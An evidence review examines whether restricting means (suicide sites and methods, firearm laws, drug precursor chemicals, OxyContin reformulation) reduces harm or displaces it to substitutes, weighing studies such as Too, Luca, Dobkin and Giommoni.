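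The ratio for all suicides, 0.97, looks like a verdict on whether the measures saved lives overall, but it can't be. Too and colleagues cite Australian studies in which the method in question accounts for about 5% of suicides. Suppose that deaths by this method fall by 23% and nobody switches to another method. The ratio for all suicides would then be

0.05 × 0.77 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.9885

or about 0.99. If instead every one of those people died by another method, it would be exactly 1. The margin of error runs from 0.83 to 1.14 and easily includes both. Even a restriction that ended all deaths by this method, with no switching, would bring the ratio down only to 0.95.

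The ratio of 1.04 for deaths by other methods has the same limitation. Full switching would raise those deaths by about 1.2%, a ratio of 1.01. The margin around 1.04 runs from 0.90 to 1.22, so the result is consistent with both full switching and none. Detecting an effect this small in a national total requires far more data than these studies had. Switching would have been easier to detect after Britain's gas change because gas accounted for 40% or more of all suicides when the change began.

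Too and colleagues conclude that the displacement argument is probably false. Their data support this fairly well for movement between sites of the same type. The evidence is uncertain for movement to different types of site, and there is almost none on movement to other methods.

### How a finding of displacement changed

An earlier review from the same research group, published in 2013, had a more worrying result. It pooled six studies and found that deaths at other sites rose by 44% after a restriction. Deaths at the protected sites fell by 86%, and total deaths by the method fell by 28%, so displacement was partial. But a 44% rise is large, and opponents of such measures could reasonably cite it.

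Most of that apparently general rise came from a single study with a few years of data from one Canadian city. The same researchers later repeated the analysis with a longer period after the restriction and found no change at other sites. The longer period included years of heavy media coverage of the protected site and years of little coverage. The early rise may therefore have reflected publicity, which can itself lead to further deaths, rather than people finding one site closed and going to another. Short follow-up may have overstated displacement in this case, though the usual concern is that it will miss displacement that appears later.

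In *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews covering 179 separate studies. They conclude that restricting access is likely to reduce suicide, but that some deaths moved to other sites and, after the gas changes, to other methods. Their evidence for movement between sites still includes the 44% figure from 2013. Their searches ended in March 2025, before Too and colleagues published their newer analysis in June, so the 20 reviews do not include it.

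Steeg and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence pooled seven studies. It gives a ratio of 1.46 for other sites, with a margin of error from 0.84 to 2.54. That result is not statistically significant, but it is too imprecise to rule out an increase at those sites.

The large number of reviews gives a false impression of how much is known. Ten of the 20 covered restrictions at single sites, but between them they drew on only 22 studies, many of which appeared in several reviews. One unusual study can therefore reappear as if several reviews had confirmed it independently. Steeg and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 reviews "critically low" in quality, mostly because the reviewers had not registered a plan in advance or had not explained why they excluded particular studies. The rating applies to the reviews and not to the underlying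 studies, so it is a reason for caution about their summaries, not proof that the restrictions failed. (Steeg and colleagues also cover firearm laws, where they found small effects and weaker evidence.)

### A short crisis and a preferred method

When a method is restricted, not everyone switches to another. Researchers usually explain this by saying that most suicidal crises are short and that many people have a particular method in mind and don't readily accept another. A restriction can therefore delay an attempt until the danger has passed. *Overview evidence on interventions for population suicide with an eye to identifying* adds that delay gives the person time to reconsider and other people time to step in. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, a review, calls this argument the "fundamental assumption" behind restricting access.

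Studies of death rates test the consequence of this explanation, not the explanation itself. There is some support for the part about preference. Gunnell and colleagues found that older men rarely switched, despite easy access to an alternative. Too and colleagues cite Australian data in which over 70% of people who died at frequently used sites had lived more than 5 km away, which suggests that a site's reputation or personal meaning drew them there. They may not have known of other sites, or may not have wanted them. But their willingness to travel fits less well with the idea of a brief impulse.

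The fall in deaths has another possible explanation besides short crises. Many people may switch, but to methods they more often survive. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* mentions this possibility as a second benefit of restriction. In the formula, the first explanation makes *s* small and the second makes *r* small. Death counts give only the product of *s* and *r*, so they can't separate the two explanations.

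Counts of non-fatal attempts would help to show whether restrictions reduce attempts or only deaths, but Steeg and colleagues found few. After Britain limited the amount of a common medicine that shops could sell at once, hospital admissions for poisoning with it fell by 11% to 31% in five of six studies. That suggests fewer attempts, but it doesn't show whether some people switched to another method. Among studies of measures that made pesticides harder to get without banning them, only one was large enough to be informative, and it found no evidence of fewer poisonings.

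The long British series is evidence against one version of the displacement argument, that restrictions merely postpone deaths. If people stopped by the restriction in the 1960s had died by another method a year or two later, the annual suicide total would have recovered. In 1977 it was still 31% below its 1963 level. To test the crisis explanation directly, researchers would need to follow people whom a restriction had stopped and record whether they tried again, and by what method. None of the reviews cited here reports such a test for the gas or pesticide restrictions.

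Clarke and Mayhew argued from the gas case that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as deeply motivated as suicide, it should also prevent crime, since most crime has weaker motives. This assumes that the strength of a motive decides whether people switch methods. If the crisis explanation is right, how long the motive lasts matters at least as much. A suicidal crisis may pass before the person finds another method, but someone who steals for a living will still need money next month.

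## Firearm laws: did deaths by other means rise?

Clarke and Mayhew argued that most crime has weaker motives than suicide. If so, restricting guns should prevent some killings and not merely change the weapon. Firearm laws are a good test of this because death records give the method of both homicides and suicides. Researchers ask whether gun deaths fell after a law, and whether deaths by other means rose enough to cancel the fall.

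### Does the weapon affect whether the victim dies?

Zimring (1968), in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, concluded from Chicago police records that many attackers are not set on killing. He was testing a 1958 argument by the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang that few killings would be avoided if attackers had no gun, because they would kill with another weapon. Of the city's homicides in 1967, 82% grew out of altercations, such as domestic quarrels or disputes over money and drink. In 54%, the killer, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30% of the people who died in shootings had more than one wound, so most of the attackers probably stopped shooting with bullets left in the gun.

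When an attacker hasn't firmly decided to kill, the weapon strongly affects whether the victim dies. Between 1965 and 1967, Chicago police recorded 6,360 gun attacks, of which 777 were fatal, and 16,518 knife attacks, of which 391 were fatal. That is about 12 deaths per 100 gun attacks and 2.4 per 100 knife attacks, so r in the formula e + s × r is about 0.2 for a gun attacker who switches to a knife. If every gun attacker had used a knife and nothing else had changed, there would have been about 150 deaths instead of 777.

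Zimring tested whether guns were deadlier than knives only because people who really wanted to kill chose guns. He used four weeks of assault records from late 1967 to see where victims had been wounded. Of the knife attacks, 70% caused wounds to vital areas such as the head, chest or abdomen, compared with 56% of the gun attacks. He then made the assumption least favourable to his argument, counting every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that caused deeper wounds to vital areas. Gun attacks were still two and a half times as deadly as knife attacks.

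Zimring did not claim that removing guns would prevent four-fifths of gun killings. Some killers are determined enough to use whatever weapon they could find, and he could not tell how many. He also predicted the effect of a restriction from differences between weapons, without observing an actual restriction.

### Waiting periods for handguns

Many US states have at some time made handgun buyers wait, typically two to seven days, before collecting the gun. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. The study covered 1970 to 2014, though some models used fewer years.

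The study also used the federal Brady Act as a natural experiment. From February 1994 to November 1998, the act required a wait of up to five days for handgun purchases from licensed dealers while police checked the buyer's background. It imposed new waiting periods on 19 states, and these are less likely than laws the states chose themselves to reflect something already happening there.

The table gives the estimated effects from their models with economic and demographic controls. The models in the second column of results also allow each state to have its own long-run trend. A dagger marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

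| Deaths | 1977–2014 | 1977–2014, with state trends | Brady Act study, 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17%† | −12%† | −17%† |
| Homicides by other means | −4% | −3% | −7% |
| All homicides | −12%† | −8% | −14%† |
| Gun suicides | −7%† | −1% | −6%† |
| Suicides by other means | −1% | +5% | +2% |
| All suicides | −2%† | +2% | −4% |

The homicide results are fairly strong evidence against full displacement. Over the whole period, the average state had 5.7 gun homicides and about 2.8 other homicides a year per 100,000 adults. If other killings had fully offset a 17% fall in gun homicides, homicides by other means would have risen by about 35%. The estimate is a 4% fall, with a margin of error that extends to a rise of about 4%.

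It is harder to tell whether the would-be shooters gave up or attacked with something less deadly. If all of them had switched to weapons a fifth as deadly, as Zimring's figures suggest for knives, homicides by other means would have risen by only about 7%. The main model narrowly rules out a rise that large. When state trends are added, the expected rise is about 5% and the margin of error reaches 6%, so that model can't rule it out. Total killings fall in either case, but the number of attacks may not.

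The suicide results are much less stable. In the main model, gun suicides fall and suicides by other means barely change. When state trends are added, the fall in gun suicides almost disappears and other suicides rise. Even in the Brady Act study, the rise in suicides by other means offsets roughly 18% of the fall in gun suicides with controls, but more than 80% without any. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that some of their models suggest partial substitution.

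*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) found much less switching. It compared ten states that adopted a waiting period with 13 that never did, using county death records from 1959 to 2019. Gun suicides fell by 12%, or 0.92 per 100,000 people, and suicides by other means rose by 0.6%, or 0.03 per 100,000. On these figures, switching offset only about 3% of the fall in gun suicides.

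Some of Hadah and colleagues' other results cast doubt on that estimate. Suicides by other means fell significantly among men, white people and people over 55, although a waiting period restricts only guns. In states that repealed their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5% but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. It's difficult to see how repealing a gun law could do that, so something else was probably changing in these states. Hadah and colleagues say that states may have adopted other protective policies at the same time, and that their method may not correctly estimate how many non-gun suicides there would have been without the change in law.

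Waiting periods reduced suicide less in counties close to states without them, presumably because some residents bought guns across the border. Arnold and Priestley found this difference in county deaths from 1991 to 2019, and they suggest that a national or regional law would work better. Their work is described in a note by the data archive ICPSR, *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026).

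### Soldiers' guns at weekends

The Israeli army is an unusually clear test because it removed soldiers' access to guns only during weekend leave. Until 2006, conscripts commonly took their weapons home on these weekends. According to Means Matter's *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*, about 90% of suicides in the army between 2003 and 2005 involved a firearm. In 2006 the army ordered soldiers to leave their guns on base when they went home.

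Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues (2010), in *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy*, found that the army's suicide rate fell by 40% after soldiers had to leave their weapons on base at weekends. Most of the fall was in weekend gun suicides, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. If the policy had only delayed suicides until soldiers returned to base and got their weapons back, the weekday rate should have risen.

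A rough calculation suggests that gun suicides fell by around 45% while suicides by other means stayed about level. Of every 100 suicides before the change, about 90 were by gun and 10 by other means. A 40% fall in the total leaves 60. *An effective suicide prevention program in the Israeli Defense Forces* (Shelef, Tatsa-Laur and colleagues, 2016) reports that guns accounted for 84% of the army's suicides between 2007 and 2012. At that share, about 50 of the 60 would be by gun and 10 by other means. The years don't match exactly, and the army had so few suicides by other means each year that a small rise could go unnoticed.

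The gun rule was one part of a larger programme. The army also trained soldiers and commanders to recognise warning signs, placed mental health officers in units and tried to reduce the stigma of asking for help. Shelef and colleagues compared 766,107 conscripts who enlisted between 1992 and 2005 with 405,252 who enlisted between 2006 and 2012. Suicides fell from 24.6 to 12.7 a year, and the adjusted risk fell by 57%. The study had no comparison group, and the rate was already declining slightly before 2006.

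They think the gun restriction may account for the whole effect, because guns were by far the most common method. Eyal Fruchter, one of the authors and formerly the army's chief psychiatrist, was more cautious in an interview with Think Global Health, and credited the gun rule alone with a fall of about 30%. He helped design the programme, so his estimate isn't independent. But the fall was concentrated at weekends, which suggests that the gun rule caused much of it, since training and counselling should have helped on weekdays too.

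The army later gave up part of the rule. According to The Times of Israel, Chief of Staff Gadi Eisenkot ordered combat soldiers to take their weapons home on leave after an attack in which an off-duty soldier did not have his. In the army's judgement, the restriction had a drawback that the suicide figures did not measure.

Between March 2003 and February 2004, an army reform in Switzerland halved the number of soldiers, which reduced the number of guns in homes. *Change in suicide rates in Switzerland before and after firearm restriction* (2013) reports an interrupted time series from 1995 to 2008 for men aged 18 to 43, the group affected by the reform. Both gun suicides and total suicides fell. Suicides by other methods did not rise significantly overall, though one method became more common, and the researchers estimated that other methods replaced 22% of the fall in gun suicides. Suicide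 rates did not change significantly among women of similar ages or men aged 44 to 53, so a general improvement in the country's mental health is an unlikely explanation for the fall.

### Australia's buyback

Australia restricted far more guns at once. Its 1996 National Firearms Agreement tightened licensing and introduced a compulsory buyback of newly prohibited firearms. Hadah and colleagues describe how the government collected about 650,000 guns in 1996 and 1997 and paid owners market value, funded by a temporary tax. Owners who kept prohibited guns after the amnesty faced criminal penalties.

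Hadah and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Baker and McPhedran that associates the agreement with a later fall in gun suicides. How much of the fall the agreement caused is disputed, because gun deaths in Australia were already declining before 1996. As with China's pesticide bans, a before-and-after comparison would count the existing decline as an effect of the law. A rate that falls by 3% a year drops by 26% in ten years without any new law. The question is whether the decline became steeper, and there is no comparison group within Australia because the whole country adopted the agreement.

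Deaths by other means also have their own trends, as the British gas and South Korean pesticide figures showed, so neither a rise nor a fall in them would settle whether people switched methods. The Australian case is therefore weaker evidence about displacement than its scale suggests. For New Zealand, which tightened its laws in 1992, Hadah and colleagues cite a 46% fall in gun suicides, and 66% among people aged 15 to 24, but figures for gun suicides alone don't show how many people switched.

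### The US assault weapons ban

In 1994 the US Congress passed a ten-year ban on making and selling certain semi-automatic guns, which it called assault weapons. The relevant "other means" here are mostly other guns, since a buyer who could not get a banned model could choose a similar legal one.

Koper (2004), in *Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, evaluated the ban for the US Justice Department using data up to 2003. According to the report's overview, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72% in the six cities studied: Baltimore, Miami, Milwaukee, Boston, St. Louis and Anchorage, so the ban seems to have reduced use of the guns it covered. But Koper could not clearly credit it with any of the national fall in gun violence, and found "no discernible reduction" in how deadly or injurious gun violence was, according to The Washington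 Times (2004). He expected the effects of a renewal to be "small at best".

This may be because the banned guns accounted for too few crimes for any change to show in the totals, the same problem that Too and colleagues had with restrictions at single sites. Offenders may also have used other guns that were about as deadly, so that r was close to 1.

Manufacturers offered substitutes. The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for gun control, estimated that since the ban companies had made more than a million assault weapons with only slight, cosmetic differences from the prohibited models. The estimate counts guns made, not crimes, but it shows that a buyer rarely had to accept a gun that worked differently. Koper's results do not show how much of the ban's failure came from these copies, from older banned guns still in circulation, or from the small share of crimes that involved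 assault weapons.

### How strong the evidence is

Shank, Smolenski and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the impact of interventions changing access to lethal means*, included only suicide studies with a comparison group over the same period. They screened 8,522 studies and kept 36, most of them on firearm laws. Stricter laws were associated with little or no reduction in gun suicides or total suicides. No high-quality randomised trials met their criteria.

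The review also warns that studies of whole populations cannot prove what caused any individual's outcome. Suppose a state adopts a waiting period and has 20 fewer suicides the next year. The totals don't show whether those 20 people tried to buy a gun, had to wait and changed their minds, or never thought of buying one. The same warning applies to a finding by RAND (2026), a US research organisation, that household gun ownership is associated with 60% of the variation in suicide rates among states. If people without guns used another method, total suicide rates should not follow gun ownership so closely. But states with many guns differ in other ways, and Alaska and Colorado have much higher suicide rates than other states with similar gun ownership.

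RAND has rated the evidence on 18 types of gun policy for a decade. Its fifth and final scheduled edition, published in January 2026, draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. The ratings below come from a summary of that edition, *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026). "Supportive" is the strongest rating, followed by "moderate" and "limited". A dash means the summary gives no rating for that outcome.

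| Law | Effect on gun deaths | Effect on deaths by all means |
|---|---|---|
| Safe storage of guns away from children | Supportive: fewer gun suicides and gun homicides among the young | — |
| Higher minimum age to buy | Supportive: fewer gun suicides among the young | Limited: fewer suicides among young adults |
| Waiting periods | Moderate: fewer gun suicides; limited: fewer gun homicides | Moderate: fewer homicides; limited: fewer suicides |
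| Background checks by dealers | Moderate: fewer gun homicides | — |
| Background checks on private sales | — | Moderate: fewer homicides |
| Permit to purchase | Limited: fewer gun homicides | Limited: fewer homicides |
| Gun bans under domestic violence orders | Moderate: fewer gun killings of partners | Moderate: fewer killings of partners |
| Removal of guns from people judged dangerous ("red flag" laws) | Limited: fewer gun suicides | Limited: fewer suicides |
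| Easier permits to carry concealed guns | Supportive: more gun homicides | Supportive: more homicides |
| Wider right to use deadly force ("stand your ground") | Supportive: more gun homicides | Supportive: more homicides |

The ratings measure confidence, not the size of an effect. For minimum ages and waiting periods, RAND is more confident about the effect on gun suicides than on all suicides. People switching to other methods could explain that difference, but so could noise, since suicides by other means add variation unrelated to guns. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, RAND's estimates for individual laws were generally small and quite uncertain five or more years after a law took effect. Napoletano reports only limited evidence that bans on high-capacity magazines make mass shootings rarer or less deadly.

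### Which laws met a close substitute

The assault weapons ban left the closest substitute available, because manufacturers could sell nearly the same gun under a different specification. Waiting periods left one available near state borders, where buyers could get the same gun a short drive away. In both cases, people could still get a gun that was about as deadly.

The Israeli rule kept soldiers from having their service weapons at home on weekends, and there was no detectable rise in suicides by other methods or on other days. Attackers facing a waiting period still had knives and other weapons, but these kill less often, and homicides by other means did not rise. Gun bans for people under domestic violence orders seem to fit the same pattern, since RAND rates the evidence that they reduce all partner killings as highly as the evidence that they reduce partner killings with guns.

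The evidence on switching to other methods is unsettled for suicides under US waiting periods. Other methods are available to almost everyone, and estimates of how much of the fall in gun suicides they offset range from about 3% to more than 80%. In the models with state trends, total suicides rise. The Swiss estimate of 22% comes from a better design, with two comparison groups, and is probably the best single estimate of switching when guns become scarcer in homes.

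## Precursor chemicals: how suppliers adapted to controls

When the US banned assault weapons, manufacturers sold near copies that complied with the law. Drug makers have stronger reasons to adapt, because they depend on repeat customers and already break the law. Controls on precursor chemicals have produced a long record of how, and how quickly, suppliers respond to restrictions.

*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) distinguishes precursors, which become part of the finished drug, from essential chemicals, which are needed for processing but do not end up in the drug. Most writers, including those cited below, call controls on both kinds "precursor regulation". Nearly all these chemicals have legal uses, so governments seldom ban them. Instead, governments usually require sellers to register, keep records and report unusual orders, or limit how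 much a shop may sell to one customer.

A drug maker who loses access to a precursor chemical can leave the business (desistance), find another way to make the drug (switching), or get the same chemical by smuggling or theft (evasion). While makers adjust, the drug should become scarcer, weaker and more expensive, and users should buy less of it or turn to another drug. Displacement can therefore happen among both suppliers and users. The drug's price helps distinguish the two. If it soon returns to its old level, suppliers have probably replaced what they lost.

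### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine precursors, in part by closing a company that was diverting chemicals to illegal producers, and the market briefly collapsed. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but they found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

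Within four months, methamphetamine cost about the same as it had before the shortage. The drug's purity recovered more slowly, as did the numbers of arrests and of people entering hospital or drug treatment, but after a year and a half all of these were close to their old levels. Suppliers had evidently found other sources.

Few methamphetamine users seem to have switched to other drugs during the shortage. In their systematic review *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Jepsen and Murray report that California hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change after the closure. Alcohol admissions rose slightly, and marijuana arrests also rose.

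In a 2003 editorial, *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, the drug policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins argue that the benefit of a control depends on its total effect over time, not on the size of its initial effect. Suppose that a shortage halved hospital admissions at once, and that they then climbed back in a straight line over 18 months. The shortage would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. A rule that cut admissions by 10% and kept them there would prevent as many in 45 months, and would go on preventing more.

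Reuter and Caulkins also compared methamphetamine with other drugs before and after three federal controls took effect in 1989, 1995 and 1997. They were checking a study by Cunningham and Liu, which had found sharp falls in methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in western states after all three. The table shows the changes they report in national emergency department records and in medical examiners' records of deaths in six cities.

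| Records mentioning the drug | 1989 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits, methamphetamine | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| Emergency visits, other drugs | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Deaths, methamphetamine | +9% | −4% | −23% |
| Deaths, cocaine and heroin | −26% | 0% | −3% |

The 1995 and 1997 figures for emergency visits are good evidence for the controls, because visits for other drugs rose slightly while those for methamphetamine fell by about a third. In 1989 visits for other drugs fell too. The Colombian and US governments had just begun a crackdown on cocaine, after traffickers assassinated the leading candidate for Colombia's presidency, and the same 1989 law also covered chemicals for cocaine and heroin. Falls in those two drugs therefore say little either way. But emergency mentions of marijuana, which needs no such chemicals, also fell by about a third. Nobody has fully explained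 why. Something other than the law was evidently reducing emergency mentions of drugs in general, and it may account for much of the methamphetamine decline as well. (California arrests for marijuana did not fall, so the comparison depends on the measure.)

In the six cities, deaths involving methamphetamine hardly changed around the 1995 shortage, although emergency visits fell by nearly a third nationally. Reuter and Caulkins also found no price increase in 1995 in the government's national series. A four-month spike can be hard to see in noisy data, but a tripling of the price should have shown up. On the other hand, the share of male arrestees in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The shortage was almost certainly real, but its size is less certain than the headline figures suggest.

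### Limits on cold medicines

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, rank the shortage among the largest and most abrupt reductions in the availability of a drug in any developed country in 40 years. They warn against using it to predict the effects of ordinary measures. A modest restriction may mostly deter the least addicted users, who cause the least harm.

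Federal laws passed between 1988 and 2000 controlled methamphetamine precursors in only some kinds of product. After each law, producers moved to sources it did not cover, and eventually many were extracting precursors from ordinary cold medicines. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states responded by requiring shops to keep these medicines out of customers' reach and limit how much each customer could buy. Most of these states also required buyers to show identification. In 2006, a federal law imposed similar rules nationwide.

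States imposed the limits at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could use a difference-in-differences design, as Luca and colleagues did for waiting periods. Dobkin's team estimates that the limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Small laboratories closed most often, so domestic output fell less, by about 25%.

Closing the home laboratories does not seem to have reduced methamphetamine use. The study found no evidence that the price rose after adjusting for purity, and no significant change in positive drug tests among employees or hospital patients. Drug arrests did not change either. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that people got methamphetamine made elsewhere, which fits reports from the Drug Enforcement Administration that imports from Mexico were rising at the time. They still count the closures as a success, because home production leaves toxic waste.

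Freylejer and Orr (2023), in *Import substitution in illicit methamphetamine markets*, estimated how much imports offset the effect of precursor controls on US methamphetamine prices. They modelled methamphetamine production using data on prices and laboratory seizures, then calculated what the price would have been if buyers could not have turned to Mexican supply. The controls raised the cost of producing in the US by 114% to 190%, but imports cancelled between 62% and 83% of the effect on prices. Mexican suppliers already had customers, much as open-weight models already exist alongside hosted ones.

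According to Giommoni and colleagues' summary of the study, the import share rose from about 60% to between 75% and 85% in areas closest to the border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in those farthest away. Prices still rose, by 30% to 35% near the border and by 40% to 55% far from it. These increases conflict with the finding of no price change. The data on illegal drug prices come from purchases by law enforcement officers and are patchy, so a rise of a third could be hard to detect. But a rise that large should have reduced use, and the drug tests show no sign of a drop.

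The price rise might also have increased crime. Giommoni and colleagues report that d'Este (2021) found small but significant increases after the state laws, of 3.7% for larceny, 3.2% for burglary and 2.7% for aggravated assault. If users were stealing to pay a higher price, that would favour Freylejer and Orr's account.

The controls also made the medicines harder for people with colds to buy. Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, judge that precursor controls were probably worthwhile at first. Producers then adapted, which weakened the controls, but law-abiding customers still had to follow the rules. A control that is worthwhile in its first year may therefore no longer be worthwhile by its tenth.

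### Why 23 of 37 controls failed

Giommoni and colleagues' review is the most complete account of this research. They found 26 studies, published between 2003 and 2023, that met a minimum standard for study design. Of these, 24 were interrupted time series and 20 came from the US. The studies evaluated 37 interventions, of which the reviewers classed 14 as effective and 23 as ineffective. They did not pool the results because the rules and outcomes differed too much.

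One of three proposed explanations for the failures is that some controls covered chemicals that drug makers weren't using. In 2005, for example, the US extended its control of a chemical used in heroin production to certain mixtures containing it, and heroin's price, its purity and the amount seized did not change. Heroin makers didn't need the mixtures, though the rule may still have closed off a fallback for later, which no before-and-after study would detect. When the US first controlled the pure chemical in 1989, by contrast, the price of heroin rose by 93%, its purity fell by 40%, and the disruption lasted two to five years.

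Other controls reached only small producers, because large producers don't buy their ingredients at pharmacies. After Mississippi began requiring a prescription for the relevant cold medicines in 2010, laboratory seizures fell by 50% to 77%, depending on the study, but the price of methamphetamine did not change.

The remaining failures came from suppliers who found a new source or route. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no overall change in arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009. Small-scale producers had dominated the Czech market, but organised groups and foreign nationals became more involved after the change, and they could get the chemicals in neighbouring countries with looser rules. American state borders pose a similar problem for gun waiting periods,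 but in the Czech case suppliers crossed the border for their customers.

Canada's controls of 2003 and 2004 may have made the methamphetamine problem worse. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in Canada rose by 20% after the second stage and 21% after the third, and methamphetamine in the US became purer after the first two. The researchers suggested that sophisticated organisations had taken over from small producers, which the policing guide calls replacement. Giommoni doubts this, because other research found that the number of sellers, importers and exporters in Canada was growing in those years, which is hard to reconcile with a takeover by a few large groups. It is also odd that three similar measures within a year would raise US purity twice and then lower it.

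The 14 successes comprise five of the ten wholesale controls, seven of the 25 retail controls and both closures of individual companies. But the review counts the 1995 closure and a federal law of August 1995 as two successes, although the evidence for both comes largely from the same market collapse. Four of the retail successes are US state measures that were rated effective mainly because police found fewer laboratories. None of the studies found that these four reduced drug use. The count would be lower if "effective" meant less drug use or less harm.

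Even so, the most successful controls have had large effects. After Mexico closed a company in 2007 that it suspected of importing precursors illegally, treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and the number of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45%. A complete Mexican ban on the same precursors the following year had no measurable effect in the US, possibly because the main supplier had already gone. Still, the contrast suggests that a rule's strictness matters less than whether it removes a source producers depend on.

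Some controls also changed the drug and how people took it. Giommoni describes how a weaker form of methamphetamine became more common in the US after Mexico tightened its controls in 2005, and how users moved from injecting to smoking, which is less dangerous, as Mexican supply replaced American. In the formula e + s × r, users had switched to a product with a lower r. A study that counted only users would have missed this benefit.

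### How long the effects lasted

Giommoni and colleagues found that the effects of controls aimed at methamphetamine typically lasted between four months and two years. The 1989 law affected heroin for two to five years and cocaine for only one or two, but a 2006 control affected cocaine for at least seven. The reviewers' explanation is that methamphetamine producers can easily change their ingredients and move their operations, whereas heroin and cocaine production depends more on particular places and has fewer usable alternatives. This is plausible, though their own evidence includes an exception, since the fall in American methamphetamine use after the Mexican closure had only partly reversed by 2014, seven years later.

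The best evidence that a restriction can have a lasting effect comes from 2006, when the US controlled a chemical used to make cocaine. The chemical was a close substitute for one the US had controlled in 1989. American production and exports of the substitute had surged in the early 2000s, which suggests that cocaine producers had switched to it in response to the first control. After the second control, the price of cocaine in the US doubled, its purity fell by 35%, and the number of people who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Researchers tracked these measures for five to eight years and found little or no recovery. This pattern suggests that the first restriction had only a short effect because it left a substitute available, and that the effect lasted once the government restricted the substitute too.

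Caulkins said the study was either the "most significant drug policy paper of this century" or wrong. Giommoni raises two serious doubts, the first about timing. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca harvest to an American street, yet the American market changed almost as soon as the rule took effect. Some of that time passes before processing, when the chemical isn't yet needed, but even a lag of six to twelve months would not fit the study's dates. Cunningham's team, which did the research, replies that producers kept no stockpiles, so a shortage in Colombia changed prices in New York at once. Giommoni finds that hard to believe for cocaine.

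The other reason for doubt is that Colombia changed its drug strategy in the same year. A new defence minister took office in July 2006 and moved resources from destroying coca crops to stopping production and shipments. Between 2006 and 2009, cocaine seizures rose by 60% and laboratory closures by 26%. The new strategy and the chemical controls came within months of each other, so the time series can't separate their effects. Comparing cocaine with other drugs in the US doesn't help, because Colombia's strategy, like the controls, affected only cocaine.

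Giommoni and colleagues propose checking whether other countries that get their cocaine from South America also had a shortage, as they should have if the chemical control caused it. A shortage there would rule out explanations specific to the US, such as a change in fashion among users, but it would not rule out Colombia's new strategy, which would also have affected those countries. The control may well have contributed to the long decline in cocaine use, but it is not safe to credit it with the whole decline.

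### OxyContin and the move to heroin

In the cases so far, users of a restricted drug mostly bought it from a different supplier or, for a time, used less of it. But many American users of OxyContin, a prescription opioid painkiller, changed to a more dangerous drug when they lost the version they preferred. Many people had misused OxyContin by tampering with the pills, and in August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that was much harder to tamper with.

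Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that consumption of prescription opioids stopped rising in the month the pill was reformulated. Heroin deaths began to climb the month after, and grew faster in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get before the change. Combined deaths from opioids and heroin did not fall, because each opioid death that the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

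If total deaths stayed level, heroin must have been deadlier than the old pills for the people who switched, unless everyone who gave up the pills moved to heroin. In the formula, r must equal the threshold (1 − e)/s. If half of the misuse continued with prescription pills, a quarter moved to heroin and a quarter stopped, r would be 0.5/0.25 = 2, so each person who moved to heroin would be twice as likely to die as before. Some people were probably better off because they stopped, and others were much worse off.

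*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) reached a similar conclusion by comparing states. States with the most OxyContin misuse before 2010 had the largest increases in heroin deaths afterwards. An earlier version of the paper reports less evidence that overall opioid deaths fell, and suggests that users may also have moved to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid more dangerous than heroin. The harm from the substitutes may therefore have grown after people switched.

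According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, studies linked the new pill to fewer reports to poison control centres, fewer overdose deaths and less past-month use involving the type of drug it targeted. The pill succeeded by those measures, but researchers dispute its benefit for the whole population.

Prescription monitoring had a similar result. Many US states keep databases that show doctors which controlled drugs a patient has already received. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, found that doctors then prescribed opioids to fewer patients. Long-term users got prescriptions from other states or switched to heroin, and the extra heroin overdoses offset the reduction in hospital stays and deaths from prescription opioids.

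But the opioid evidence is mixed. Soliman found in *Disrupting drug markets* that official action against a single doctor who oversupplied opioids reduced opioid dispensing in the county by 10%, and that the reduction grew over time. Many users turned to heroin here too, but total overdose deaths fell. The market is very concentrated, with about 1% of prescribing doctors accounting for nearly half of all doses, as Soliman explained on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*.

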